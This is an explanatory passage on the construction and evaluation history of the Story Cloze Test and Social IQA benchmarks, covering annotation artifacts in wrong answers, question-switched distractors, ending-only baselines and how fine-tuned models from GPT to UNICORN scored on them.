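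They collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories and tried two ways of producing wrong endings. The first added rules to the 2016 procedure. The two endings had to stay on the subject of the story, differ in length by no more than two words and, where possible, have a similar tone.

In the second, the story's original fifth sentence was the right ending. Another worker changed that sentence so that the story no longer made sense. The changed sentence had to make sense on its own, and its length had to be within three words of the original's. Workers could not simply add "not" before a verb or a description.

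| System | Rules added to the old procedure | Editing the real ending |
|---|---|---|
| EndingReg (endings only) | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues' system | 64.9% | 64.1% |

Sharma and colleagues chose the second method, which kept EndingReg's score slightly lower. It did so even though it dropped the rule that one person writes both endings and set original endings against wrong ones, the combination that Schwartz and colleagues had found easiest to tell apart. An editor who changes part of a sentence keeps much of its length, structure and punctuation, so most of the original author's habits appear in both endings and don't help distinguish them. Instructions alone achieve little. Under the first method, workers had to match length and, if they could, tone, and EndingReg still scored 70.9%.

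Three more workers then checked every story with each of its endings, as in 2016, and Sharma and colleagues kept only the items on which all three agreed. The resulting dataset, Story Cloze v1.5, has 1,571 items in each of its validation and test halves. The team counted how often each sequence of words, characters or parts of speech occurred in right and in wrong endings, and the spread of the differences was about half that in v1.0.

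| System | v1.0 test | v1.5 test |
|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and colleagues' system | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| EndingReg (endings only) | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Averaged word vectors | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| Sentiment, last sentence | 52.2% | 52.5% |

The leading system scored almost 17 points lower on the new test. It did worse than a program that was not shown the story, and only slightly better than a simple 2016 baseline that averaged word vectors. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the system had learned the biases of v1.0 rather than understanding the stories. They argued that patterns in the endings could influence its choices because its event sequences included the endings.

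That is probably right in part, but the drop in score overstates how much the system had relied on giveaways. When one ending is an edited copy of the other, the two tend to share a topic and often a mood. Two of the system's three sources of evidence would then be less useful, even in cases where they had not depended on giveaways. A system that reads the story can lose points both because the giveaways are gone and because the endings are harder to tell apart, and the two scores cannot separate these causes.

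EndingReg's 64.4% is far above chance. Sharma and colleagues themselves called the score high for a model that ignores the story, and wrote that the new endings must contain other hidden patterns. Their conference slides, *Tackling the Biases in the Story Cloze Test Endings* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018), give a much lower 55.8% for EndingReg on v1.5, and 55.6% for the University of Washington classifier. The slides also describe the final dataset as still to come, so the two EndingReg scores may belong to different versions of it. Cui and colleagues' results fit the higher score better. Their BERT-based system got 69.1% on the hidden v1.5 test set from the endings alone. The rebuild had reduced the patterns in the endings but not removed them, and a stronger program could use more of those that remained.

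### Who takes the shortcut

The ending-only scores prove that the endings contain a clue, but not that a system with access to the story depends on it. Comparing the same approach with and without the story gives some idea of whether it does.

| System | Test | Endings only | With story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihaylov and Frank, word vectors | v1.0 | 70.7% | 72.4% |
| Cai, Tu and Gimpel, neural network | v1.0 | 72.5% | 74.7% |
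| Srinivasan and colleagues, fourth sentence only | v1.0 | 72.6% | 76.5% |
| Cui and colleagues, without BERT | v1.0 | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Cui and colleagues, with BERT | v1.0 | 80.6% | 90.1% |
| Cui and colleagues, with BERT | v1.5 | 69.1% | 82.0% |

Access to the story raised accuracy by about two to four points for the systems without BERT, which could reach nearly the same accuracy on v1.0 from the endings alone. It raised the BERT-based system's accuracy by 9.5 points on v1.0, or about 178 items, and by about 13 points on v1.5. That system was also the best at choosing from the endings alone.

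The gap can also understate how much a system uses the story. On many items, the story and the wording of the endings point to the same answer, so a system that uses the story might still choose correctly from the endings alone when the story is removed. A large gap therefore shows that a system uses the story, but a system with a small gap may use it too.

To find out whether a model relies on the clue, researchers need items on which the clue and the context disagree. Srikanth and Rudinger edited examples to create such items for natural language inference, a field where Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, had found the same sort of shortcut in several of ten datasets. The edits covered six possible changes from one answer to another. In five of them, a model that could read the context gave the new correct answer 76% to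 90% of the time. In the sixth, where a statement that had been merely possible now followed from the context, it did so only 42% of the time. Since the same model could overrule the giveaway in most cases and fail to in others, it makes little sense to ask whether a model as a whole "uses the shortcut". Srikanth and Rudinger describe strong scores without context as "agnostic warning signs".

A low score without context would not have shown that v1.5 was free of shortcuts either. Besides the code words they planted, Feng and colleagues found real pairs of sentences in which a single word from the context completed a shortcut. Photographs of children smiling at a camera were common in their data, so a model could learn that "camera" in the first sentence and "crying" in the second meant a contradiction.

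Something similar can happen in the Story Cloze Test. In an example from Cui and colleagues, Janet trains hard for a wrestling meet, both wrestlers try their hardest, and the match ends in a tie. The right ending says Janet was content with the result, and the wrong one says she won the first place trophy. Cui and colleagues treat this as a bias, because the word "tie" in the story's last sentence is enough to rule out "won". But a person would use the same word, along with the everyday knowledge that nobody wins a tied match. A program that had only learned that "tie" and "won" seldom appear together would also get the item right, whether or not people changed how they write wrong endings.

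Maarten Sap, who had worked on the ending-only classifier, later made Social IQA with his colleagues and had to guard against the same problem in their own test. They took some of its wrong answers from sentences that people had written as correct answers to other questions.

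## 2019: Social IQA and its two kinds of wrong answers

### ATOMIC and its nine kinds of inference

The situations and question types in Social IQA come from ATOMIC, a database of everyday events with their likely causes and effects. To build it, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (*ATOMIC*, 2018) gathered 24,313 short events from stories, books, common phrases and idioms. ROCStories was one of the sources, so Story Cloze and Social IQA share some raw material. The team replaced people with placeholders and left a blank where the details varied too much, as in "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor". If an event contained more than one reference to a person, crowd workers decided which references meant the same person, because "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" have very different consequences.

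Workers then wrote what they could infer from each event. The team asked people instead of extracting the inferences from text because writers tend to leave out what everybody knows. Pichotta and Mooney had made the same point about event chains. ATOMIC has nine kinds of inference. The last column of the table gives the number of Social IQA development questions based on each, as reported in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022).

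| Inference | Example from ATOMIC | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Why X did it | X makes Y's coffee to be helpful | 238 |
| What X had to do first | X puts the coffee in the filter | 228 |
| What X is like | X is helpful | 287 |
| What X wants to do next | X adds cream and sugar | 338 |
| What others want to do next | After a compliment from X, Y compliments X back | 230 |
| How X feels | After complimenting Y, X feels good | 223 |
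| How others feel | Y is grateful for the coffee | 192 |
| What happens to X | X gets thanked for the coffee | 99 |
| What happens to others | Y smiles at the compliment | 119 |

Social IQA merges these into six question types. Wants make up 29% of the development questions, reactions 21%, descriptions 15%, motivations 12%, needs 12% and effects 11%. A total of 541 questions (28%) are about someone other than the main actor.

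ATOMIC accepts many answers to the same question, whereas Social IQA has a single correct label for each question. Up to three workers responded for each event and kind of inference in ATOMIC, and each could give as many as four answers. For example, a person who drinks coffee may have needed to brew it or to buy it, and both answers count. When other workers checked a random sample, they judged 86.2% of the answers valid on average, ranging from 95% for how X feels to 78% for what X is like. Sap and colleagues describe the answers as a distribution over likely inferences, unlike tasks with a single correct label.

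### From spilled food to a finished question

Social IQA took its events and kinds of inference from ATOMIC, but workers wrote new answers. In Sap and colleagues' example, a worker first filled in the blank and named the person, turning "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" into "Alex spilled food all over the floor".

In the next task, workers saw a sentence like this with an automatically generated question. They had to expand the sentence into a fuller situation by adding 7 to 25 words, and could make the question more specific. In the finished item, Alex has just prepared the food, and it makes a huge mess. The question is what Alex will want to do next. Workers also wrote two right answers, here "mop up" and "give up and order take out", and two wrong ones.

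Two more wrong answers came from a separate task, in which workers saw the same situation with a different question and wrote two correct answers to it. For example, when asked what Alex needed to do before this, they wrote "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". Sap and colleagues used these as wrong answers to the original question about what Alex will want to do next.

Each question therefore began with six candidates: two right answers, two handwritten wrong answers and two question-switched answers.

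### Why switch the question?

Workers had to make the handwritten wrong answers subtly incorrect but similar to the right ones in topic, length and style. Both distractors in the published spill item, "taste the food" and "run around in the mess", look handwritten. Few people would want to do either after spilling their food. Whoever wrote these distractors knew they had to be wrong, and the same knowledge had left traces in the wrong endings of the Story Cloze Test.

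The worker who wrote "have slippery hands" was trying to give a sensible answer, and had no reason to contradict the story or make Alex behave strangely. The answer is also about the spill, so a program can't reject it for being off topic. The timing makes it wrong, since Alex's hands were slippery before the food fell.

Switching the person works in the same way. If the second question were about what others will want to do next, a worker might write "help Alex clean up". A housemate could naturally want that, but it does not answer a question about Alex.

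The team switched questions only within three groups: wants, needs and motivations; reactions and descriptions; and effects on different people. Otherwise, an item might offer "mop up" beside "embarrassed", and a program could reject "embarrassed" because it is a feeling and the question asks for an action. The grouping also limits how a switched answer can be wrong. Questions about effects can only be switched from one person to another, so the switched answer is always about the wrong person. For questions about wants, it may be about the wrong person, the wrong time, or the reason for the original action.

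To test whether switching had worked, Sap and colleagues looked up the words of each answer in a dictionary of emotional ratings. It rates words for valence (how pleasant they are), dominance (how much control they suggest) and arousal (how intense they are). The team compared the average ratings using Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*d* = (average of A − average of B) / standard deviation

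By convention, a value below 0.2 in either direction is small.

| Compared with right answers | Valence | Dominance | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten wrong answers | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Question-switched answers | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

The handwritten wrong answers were again more negative than the right ones, even though workers had instructions to match the style. The switched answers differed from the right ones by at most about 0.1. If valence follows bell curves of equal width, a program that always chose the more pleasant of two answers would pick the right answer over a handwritten wrong one about 62% of the time, and over a switched one about 53% of the time, which is close to guessing.

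*Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (2024) describes a test that borrowed the technique. The test combines switched wrong answers with others that a language model wrote to contradict the right answer while remaining reasonable. The paper gives effect sizes below 0.1 for both kinds.

The dictionary comparison covers only the emotional tone of words. Length was not much of a clue in Social IQA either, as right answers averaged 3.65 words and wrong ones 3.58. But neither measurement would detect an answer whose grammar doesn't fit the question. In one item, Kai uses Will's computer to buy something from Amazon and then hands it back. The question is what Kai will want to do next, and the choices are "wanted to save money on shipping", "wait for the package" and "wait for the computer". The first choice reads like an answer to why Kai did it, and its past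 tense doesn't suit a question about the future. A program could reject it on grammar alone. Switching can therefore add a clue of its own, because an answer's form can show which question it was written for.

### Selection, votes and the style filter

For each question, Sap and colleagues picked one of the right answers at random and kept the two wrong answers that it least entailed. An item could therefore have two handwritten wrong answers, two switched ones or one of each. This selection helps exclude wrong answers that paraphrase the right one, such as "clean the floor" when the right answer is "mop up".

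The selection is much worse at excluding a second right answer. "Give up and order take out" doesn't follow from "mop up", but a worker had written both as correct answers to the same question. A distractor that is as sensible as the correct answer could pass the selection for the same reason.

The main protection against this was a vote. Three workers chose the best answer to each training question, and the team put the development and test questions to a second vote with five workers. The majority choice became the gold answer, and the team dropped questions without a majority. Agreement in the three-person vote was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. If the three answers were equally common, two workers chose the same one about 80% of the time.

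A majority is a weaker requirement than the unanimous ratings behind the Story Cloze Test. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. Most of five random voters will then choose the less popular answer almost a third of the time, and it will become the gold answer. The advantage of the weaker rule is that it keeps situations on which sensible people differ a little, as they often do about other people's feelings.

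Finally, the team used a neural network trained to recognise style to remove easier questions from the development and test sets. Filtering the training set the same way made no significant difference to performance, so they left its easier questions in. A model could therefore learn stylistic patterns in the training questions that would help it less in the test. As with the rebuilt Story Cloze Test, the filter could remove only the patterns its classifier could find.

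### The first scores

Sap and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on the training questions: OpenAI's GPT, an early ancestor of today's GPT models, and two sizes of BERT. Each model read the situation, the question and one answer as a single text, and did this separately for each of the three answers. It represented each text as a list of numbers *h*, which a small added network converted into a score *l*:

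*l* = *W*₂ tanh(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

Here *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b*₁ are numbers that the model learns during fine-tuning, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. Another formula turns the three scores into probabilities:

p(answer *i*) = e^*l*ᵢ / (e^*l*₁ + e^*l*₂ + e^*l*₃)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The model scores each answer independently of the others. An answer can score higher because it sounds like the right answers in the training set, regardless of the situation.

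BERT-large was the best of the three, with 64.5% on the test set, roughly 20 points below the human baseline. BERT-base scored 63.1% and GPT 63.0%, so BERT-large, about three times their size, answered only about 30 more of the 2,224 test questions correctly. The team also trained BERT-large on different numbers of questions and extended the resulting curve to estimate that it would need nearly a million to pass 80%, about thirty times as many as Social IQA has. The estimate applies only to BERT-large, and a model that had learned more before fine-tuning might need far fewer.

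To see which parts of a question BERT-large used, Sap and colleagues removed the situation, the question or both.

| Text available to BERT-large | Development accuracy |
|---|---|
| Situation, question and answers | 66.0% |
| Question and answers | 52.7% |
| Situation and answers | 52.1% |
| Answers only | 45.5% |
| None (random guessing) | 33.3% |

The 45.5% is about 240 more correct choices than guessing would give, so the answers still contained some clue. This was nevertheless a clear improvement on the Story Cloze Test. By the formula for blind guessing, BERT-large's score from the answers alone is equivalent to knowing 18% of the items, while the BERT-based system of Cui and colleagues reached the equivalent of 61% on Story Cloze v1.0 and 38% on v1.5. The systems differed, and the style filter had already removed some of the easiest Social IQA questions, so the comparison is rough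 and we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from question-switching.

It is also somewhat unclear what the 45.5% score measures. If the researchers trained a new model on the answers alone, the score shows how much that model could learn from them. If they instead gave only the answers to the model trained on complete questions, the unfamiliar format may have lowered the score, and the answers could contain more clues than 45.5% suggests.

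Sap and colleagues concluded from the two middle rows that the task requires reasoning over both the situation and the question. The drops of 13 to 14 points show that BERT-large got useful information from both, but not how it used that information.

Because of question-switching, a model's score should drop when the question is removed. If Alex's item offered "mop up", "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat", even a perfect reader who didn't know the question could only guess the right answer. But a model could use the question to raise its score without any knowledge of the situation, by learning that "grateful" answers a question about feelings and "mop up" answers a question about what comes next.

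The situation can also help a model in a shallow way. For example, the model might learn to associate stories about losing with "ashamed". It would then do better on questions about the loser than a model that couldn't see the story, even without working out who had lost.

### Wrong time and wrong person

One of the errors that Sap and colleagues selected from the development set looks like a case of this shortcut. Aubrey is older and stronger than Alex but loses to Alex at arm wrestling. The choices for how Alex would feel are "they need to practice more", "ashamed" and "boastful". The gold answer is "boastful" because Alex won, but BERT-large chose an answer that suits Aubrey. In another example, Kai fetches Carson's tools because Carson can't get them. Carson should feel grateful, but BERT-large's answer better describes Kai, who had to go to the trouble.

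Two other errors involve time. In one, Remy gives her account details to Skylar, a hotel concierge, to check in. For what Remy will want to do next, BERT-large chose "arrive at a hotel", which she must already have done. The gold answer is to get the key from Skylar. In the other, Sydney wakes up, gets dressed and is ready to start the day. BERT-large predicted that Sydney would next want to go to bed, which will presumably happen later. The gold answer is to go to work.

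BERT-large answered some items of this kind correctly. In one, Jesse goes to Addison's house to walk the dog while pet sitting, and the question is what Jesse needs to do beforehand. The model chose the answer about getting a key from Addison over the one about walking the dog, which happens in the situation itself.

These examples illustrate BERT-large's mistakes, but they don't establish that it was especially prone to confusing times or people. Many of the distractors were about the wrong time or the wrong person, so random guessing would produce many of the same mistakes. A better test would be to count how often the model chose switched and handwritten wrong answers on items that offered one of each. If it chose the switched ones more often, that would be evidence of a particular weakness. In 2022 Sap and colleagues found that GPT-3, a much larger model, also mixed up people in some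 of its answers.

The results by question type are less clear. Bhargava and Ng (2022), in *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, summarise that BERT did better on questions about effects and motivations than on those about descriptions. This matches a figure caption in the Social IQA paper, but the paper's main text lists effects among the harder types. The caption and main text both have motivations as easier and descriptions as harder.

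### When a wrong answer is partly right

A switched answer is hard to recognise by style because it is meant to be a true statement about the situation, only in answer to a different question. This also makes it risky as a wrong answer, since two questions about the same situation can have the same answer. "Get ready to eat" describes Alex before the spill, but Alex still hasn't eaten, so it could just as well describe what Alex wants to do once the floor is clean.

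Motives and next actions overlap even more often. If someone opens the fridge to make a sandwich, making a sandwich is both her motive and what she will want to do next. Feelings and descriptions can also overlap, since a person who feels proud may come across as proud. Some of these cases could drop out when the voters failed to reach a majority. But the voters saw all three answers together and had to pick the best one, so a distractor could survive even if it was only slightly worse than the gold answer.

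An item discussed by Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, shows how poorly the answers can fit the question. Jesse has just had a haircut, and Riley is looking at him. The question is what will happen to Jesse, and the choices are to give Jesse a compliment about his hair, to go for a haircut, and to see Jesse's haircut. As Palta and colleagues point out, none of the three can happen to Jesse. Riley would be the one giving the compliment and seeing the haircut, and Jesse has already gone for his haircut. A reader can still guess that the compliment is the intended answer by first rewording it as "get a compliment".

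Such problems were visible as early as 2020, when the paper *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* included a Social IQA question on which its authors were more inclined to agree with the models' answer than with the gold answer.

Ambiguous questions lower the scores of both people and models, but fine-tuned models see more than 33,000 examples of what the majority chose, so they can learn which of two defensible answers the voters tended to prefer. The people who set the human baseline had no such training, so a fine-tuned model could catch up with them partly by learning the voters' preferences.

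## 2018 to 2021: fine-tuned models approach human scores

### Learning to choose between endings

In 2018 the best score on the Story Cloze Test rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues reported the new score in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's first GPT model.

GPT is a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each word in a text as a list of numbers and updates that list, layer by layer, using other words in the text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learned to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books.

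Radford and colleagues then fine-tuned it on Story Cloze items, in much the same way as Sap and colleagues later did with Social IQA. The network read the story with each ending separately, and a set of new weights turned each result into a score *s*. With only two endings, the formula that turns the scores into probabilities, known as softmax, has a simple form:

p(ending 1) = e^*s*₁ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

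Suppose the ending in which Karen and her roommate become friends scores 1.5, and the one in which Karen hates her roommate scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the friendly ending gets a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −log p(right ending), which is 0.31 here. If a small change to the network moves the scores to 2.5 and 0.2, the probability rises to 91% and the loss falls to 0.10. Training makes such changes in every layer of the network, as well as in the new weights.

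The ending-only classifier of 2017 used the last form of the equation. People chose the features that classifier measured, whereas GPT learned its own from the whole text, including the story. But the loss depends only on the probability GPT gives the right ending, not on how it arrives at that probability. The loss falls if GPT connects accepted invitations with friendship, and it also falls if GPT gives a lower score to any ending containing "hates".

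Pretraining raised the same network's average score on eight other language tasks from 59.9 to 74.7. Radford and colleagues took the Story Cloze result as a sign that GPT handled long texts well. That may explain its gains on RACE, a set of questions about school exam passages, but it is a weak explanation for Story Cloze. Each Story Cloze item has only about 50 words, and Cui and colleagues later found that BERT hardly needed the first three sentences.

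### Adding a database of everyday knowledge

In *Incorporating Structured Commonsense Knowledge in Story Completion*, Chen, Chen and Yu (2018) combined GPT with two smaller parts to try to supply some of the knowledge that stories leave out. One part predicted the mood of the ending from the moods of the four story sentences. The other used ConceptNet, a database that links related everyday words and concepts, to compare each word in an ending with the most closely related word in each story sentence. It ignored repeated words and averaged the results. Another small network set the weight of each part for each story.

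GPT alone scored 85.3% in the paper's own tests. Adding the knowledge part raised the score to 87.2%, a gain of about 36 of the 1,871 items, and adding mood raised it to 87.6%, the full system's score.

In one of the paper's examples, Agatha buys two pet finches but can't stand their noise and mess. The right ending is that she decides to return them, and the wrong one is that she decides to buy two more. The knowledge part scored the wrong ending higher because "buy" is more closely related than "return" to the words "want" and "purchase" in the story. GPT gave the right ending a probability of 86%, which was enough to outweigh this. The database helped the system measure how closely words were related, but not predict what people do with unwanted pets.

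The system also had trouble with negation. In one story, Johnny invites Anita out, she says she isn't feeling well, and that night he sees her dancing with another man. The two endings differ only in whether Johnny asks her out again, and the system chose the wrong one. Both endings have the same key words and a neutral mood, so two of the system's three parts could not distinguish them.

Chen and colleagues also tried a version that processed the story and the ending separately and then compared the results. It scored 78.4%, over nine points less than the version that processed them as one text. This suggests that much of GPT's advantage came from connecting words in the ending with words in the story, which it can do only when it processes both together. However, the weaker version also processed the four story sentences one at a time, unlike the long passages in GPT's pretraining, which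 may explain part of the gap.

### BERT, Diff-Net and the missing story

BERT raised the score again, to 89.2%, when Cui and colleagues fine-tuned it on the validation half of the test. They then added Diff-Net, a network designed to focus on the differences between the two endings. In one item, Dave has taken Gina's pencils, and she marches to his desk and begins yelling. The endings, "Gina was very angry" and "Gina was very calm", differ only in the last word. Diff-Net compares every word in one ending with every word in the other and gives more weight to those without a close match.

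| System | v1.0 test | v1.5 test |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-Net without BERT | 77.8% | – |
| Diff-Net with a fixed BERT | 84.3% | – |
| GPT | 86.5% | – |
| GPT with mood and ConceptNet | 87.6% | – |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 89.2% | 80.7% |
| Fine-tuned BERT with Diff-Net | 90.1% | 82.0% |

Most of the improvement came from BERT, and Diff-Net added only about a point on each version of the test. The best system still made about 185 errors on v1.0 and 283 on v1.5, where the human score was 100% by construction.

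In 2017 a classifier that saw only the endings had already scored 72%, so part of BERT's gain could have come from making better use of the endings. Cui and colleagues' tests without the story give a rough estimate of that part. Adding BERT to Diff-Net raised accuracy on v1.0 by 12.3 points with the story, but by only 4.7 points, from 75.9% to 80.6%, without it. Better use of the endings could therefore account for nearly 5 of the 12 points, leaving 7 or 8 that depended on the story. The share due to the endings might be larger if Cui and colleagues removed the story only after training, a caveat that also applies to BERT-large's answers-only score on Social IQA.

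Shuffling the sentences lowered BERT's score by about three points on v1.5, compared with less than one on v1.0. Reversing them lowered the v1.5 score by only about half a point, even though this disrupts the sequence of events just as much. One possible reason is that reversal leaves the crucial fourth sentence at one end of the story, whereas shuffling often moves it to the middle. If so, even the three-point drop is weak evidence that BERT followed the events.

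### Social IQA: from 64.5% to 83.2%

Scores on Social IQA rose almost as quickly. The correct answers to the test questions were not public, so researchers submitted their models' answers to an online leaderboard run by the Allen Institute for AI, where several of the test's makers worked.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, 2019 | 64.5% |
| BART-large, 2020 | 74.0% |
| RoBERTa, 2020 | 78.0% |
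| T5-11B, 2020 | 81.4% |
| UnifiedQA, 2020 | 81.4% |
| UNICORN, 2021 | 83.2% |
| People, 900 questions | 84.4% |

RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design but had much more pretraining. T5-11B is a Google model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, about 32 times as many as BERT-large. BERT-large scored each answer separately, while T5 receives all the answers in one text and writes out its choice. *UnifiedQA* (2020), which reports the middle four scores, describes matching what the model wrote to the most similar answer on the list. Being able to compare the answers might have helped T5 when two of them were fairly sensible.

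UnifiedQA is T5-11B with extra training on several kinds of question-answering tests before its training on Social IQA. The extra training raised the score on a set of difficult school science questions from 65.4% to 75.0% but made no difference on Social IQA. With BART, a smaller model, it lowered the Social IQA score from 74.0% to 73.2%.

Training on other commonsense tests helped a little more. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) trained T5-11B on six such tests together, including Social IQA, and then further on each one. The resulting model, UNICORN, scored 83.2% on Social IQA, 1.2 points below the human score. That human score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points because it comes from 900 questions. Bhargava and Ng, in their 2022 survey, gave a human score of 88.1%, which would leave a gap of about five points. They also warned that it was unclear what gains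 on such tests meant, because the reasoning tasks behind them were still far from solved.

### What overtook the million-question estimate

In 2019, Sap and colleagues estimated that BERT-large would need nearly a million training questions to pass 80% accuracy. The model did better than guessing after a few hundred questions, and its accuracy began to level off at about 20,000. With 33,410 training questions, it scored 66% on the development set. Reaching 80% with a million would require doubling the data about five times, with a gain of roughly three points each time.

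A year later, T5-11B passed 80% after training on the original 33,410 questions. This didn't contradict the estimate, which was only for BERT-large. Lourie and colleagues proposed comparing methods by how many training examples each needs to reach the same accuracy. By that measure, T5-11B gained about as much from 33,410 questions as BERT-large would have gained from a million.

Most of the rise came before the very large models. Scores rose 13.5 points from BERT-large to RoBERTa, more than twice all later gains combined. Size alone mattered less, since T5-large is about twice the size of BERT-large but scored 73.8% on the development questions, below RoBERTa. What a model learned in pretraining seems to have mattered most, and fine-tuning on the Social IQA questions seems mainly to have taught it how to apply that knowledge.

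It is still unclear what the better models had learned to apply. BERT was better than earlier models at choosing Story Cloze endings without seeing the story. RoBERTa and T5 may likewise have been better than BERT-large at finding clues in Social IQA's answers.

Lourie and colleagues also trained T5-large on ATOMIC, the database behind Social IQA. The model had to predict an inference from an event and an event from an inference. Together with the usual training, this raised the Social IQA score from 73.8% to 75.0%. They wrote that only Social IQA benefited, perhaps because it was built from ATOMIC. That explanation is reasonable, but their results with full training data show the same 1.2-point gain on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns and blanks refer to and was not built from ATOMIC.

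### Did Social IQA training help elsewhere?

In 2019, Sap and colleagues tested whether a model learns something general about people from Social IQA that helps it on other tests. They fine-tuned BERT-large on Social IQA and then on a second task. This was either COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, or one of two sets of sentences in which a system must work out what a pronoun refers to. A typical sentence from one set, the Winograd Schema Challenge, is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where "they" means the councilmen. The other set, DPR, contains similar but slightly easier sentences.

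| Task | BERT-large, best run | With Social IQA first, best run | BERT-large, average | With Social IQA first, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 80.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 80.1% |
| Winograd | 67.0% | 72.5% | 65.5% | 69.6% |
| DPR | 79.4% | 84.0% | 71.2% | 81.7% |

The best runs improved by 13 questions out of 500 on COPA and 15 out of 273 on Winograd. The averages are more reliable, because picking the run with the highest test score favours lucky runs. The averages rose on all three tasks, and by more than ten points on DPR.

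BERT-large may have learned about people's motives and reactions from Social IQA, or it may just have had useful practice at choosing between answers before moving on to a task with very little training data. To separate these explanations, Sap and colleagues repeated the COPA experiment with SWAG in place of Social IQA. SWAG is another large multiple-choice test, in which a system chooses what happens next in a scene. BERT-large then scored 76.2% on COPA, and they concluded that both the size and the social content of Social IQA had helped.

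The comparison supports them, though how strongly depends on whether 76.2% was the best run or the average, which they don't say. If it was the best run, SWAG training made BERT-large worse than no extra training, and if it was the average, SWAG helped by about a point. Training on Social IQA gave a higher score in either case. Social IQA is also more like COPA than SWAG is, since Social IQA and COPA both ask questions about the causes and effects of everyday events, so its advantage may come partly from the way the questions are put.

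Lourie and colleagues found a smaller effect in the other direction. Training T5-large on five other commonsense tests before Social IQA raised its score from 73.8% to 75.5%, or about 33 more correct answers on the development set. Training first on two collections of general language tests raised it by less than a point, but T5's pretraining had already included both, so they added little new information.

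### Training on one test and taking another

In all these experiments, the model had further training on the second test before taking it. In their 2020 paper *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, Kejriwal and Shen left out that step. They trained a publicly available RoBERTa system on one of five commonsense tests, then tried it on the development questions of all five, changing the format of the questions where necessary but not the content.

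The system answered 76.9% of the Social IQA questions correctly after training on Social IQA, but only 49.3% to 53.1% after training on any of the other four tests. The next table shows how well it did on the other tests after training on Social IQA. The last column gives the share of its advantage over guessing that it kept when trained on Social IQA instead of the test itself.

| Test | What it asks for | Trained on the same test | Trained on Social IQA | Guessing | Advantage kept |
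|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | What happened between two events | 81.9% | 68.8% | 50% | 59% |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in a scene | 83.5% | 60.4% | 25% | 61% |
| PIQA | How to do a practical task | 75.6% | 68.7% | 50% | 73% |
| CycIC | Answers to general commonsense questions | 81.1% | 50.8% | 20% | 50% |

Kejriwal and Shen measured the drop differently, as a share of the original accuracy:

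performance loss = (accuracy after training on the same test − accuracy after training on another) / accuracy after training on the same test

For Social IQA, the loss was between 31% and 36%. For PIQA it was never more than 17%, which surprised the researchers because PIQA covers such a narrow subject. The PIQA loss was small partly because each question has only two answers. A system that had lost all its ability would still get 50% by guessing, so the loss could hardly exceed 34%. Allowing for guessing makes the Social IQA result look worse, since the system kept only 37% to 45% of its advantage over guessing when it had trained on something else.

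The systems also differed in which questions they got right. Of the 1,503 Social IQA questions that the system trained on Social IQA answered correctly, only 297 were also answered correctly by all four systems trained on other tests. If each system had learned much the same common sense from its own test, they should have agreed on many more.

Kejriwal and Shen thought the most plausible explanation was that RoBERTa had learned biases specific to each test. They suggested hiding the questions to see whether RoBERTa could choose correctly from the answers alone, but left that for later research.

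Some of the drop also has a less damaging explanation. Because of the question-switched answers, a system has to learn to attend to the exact question in Social IQA. In one item, Aubrey gets petrol and some snacks for a drive, and the question is why. The sensible answer is to have fuel, but another choice is to find a petrol station to stop at, which Aubrey had to do first. All four systems trained elsewhere chose that wrong answer. Three of them had trained on tests with only one kind of question, such as what happens next, so their training did little to teach them the difference between a motive and an earlier step. Their scores of 51% to 53% are close to the 52.1% that BERT-large got when Sap and colleagues removed the question. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CycIC has varied questions and the system trained on it did worst, perhaps partly because it had by far the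 fewest training examples.

Training on a test's questions can teach a model what kind of answer they require, which is legitimate, or that wrong answers tend to sound unpleasant, which is not. Kejriwal and Shen's experiment shows that a large part of the 76.9% score depended on training with Social IQA's own questions, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of learning. People needed no such practice, but they could read the instructions, while RoBERTa could learn what a new test required only from thousands of examples.

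## 2020 to 2026: scores without training, and why the scoring method matters

From 2020, researchers also gave the two tests to language models that had not been trained on either. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only the item, and in few-shot testing it begins with some solved examples. Either way, the model can't learn the crowd workers' habits from thousands of labelled questions. But the researchers have to decide how to turn the model's output into an answer, and on Social IQA that decision can change the score by more than 20 points.

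### Two ways to get an answer out of a model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Answer-likelihood scoring uses these probabilities directly. For a question *q* and an answer *a* with the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the summed score is

log P(*a* | *q*) = log P(*t*₁ | *q*) + log P(*t*₂ | *q*, *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*ₙ | *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

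Every extra token adds another negative number, so the sum favours short answers. The usual remedy is to divide by length:

length-normalised score = log P(*a* | *q*) / length of *a*

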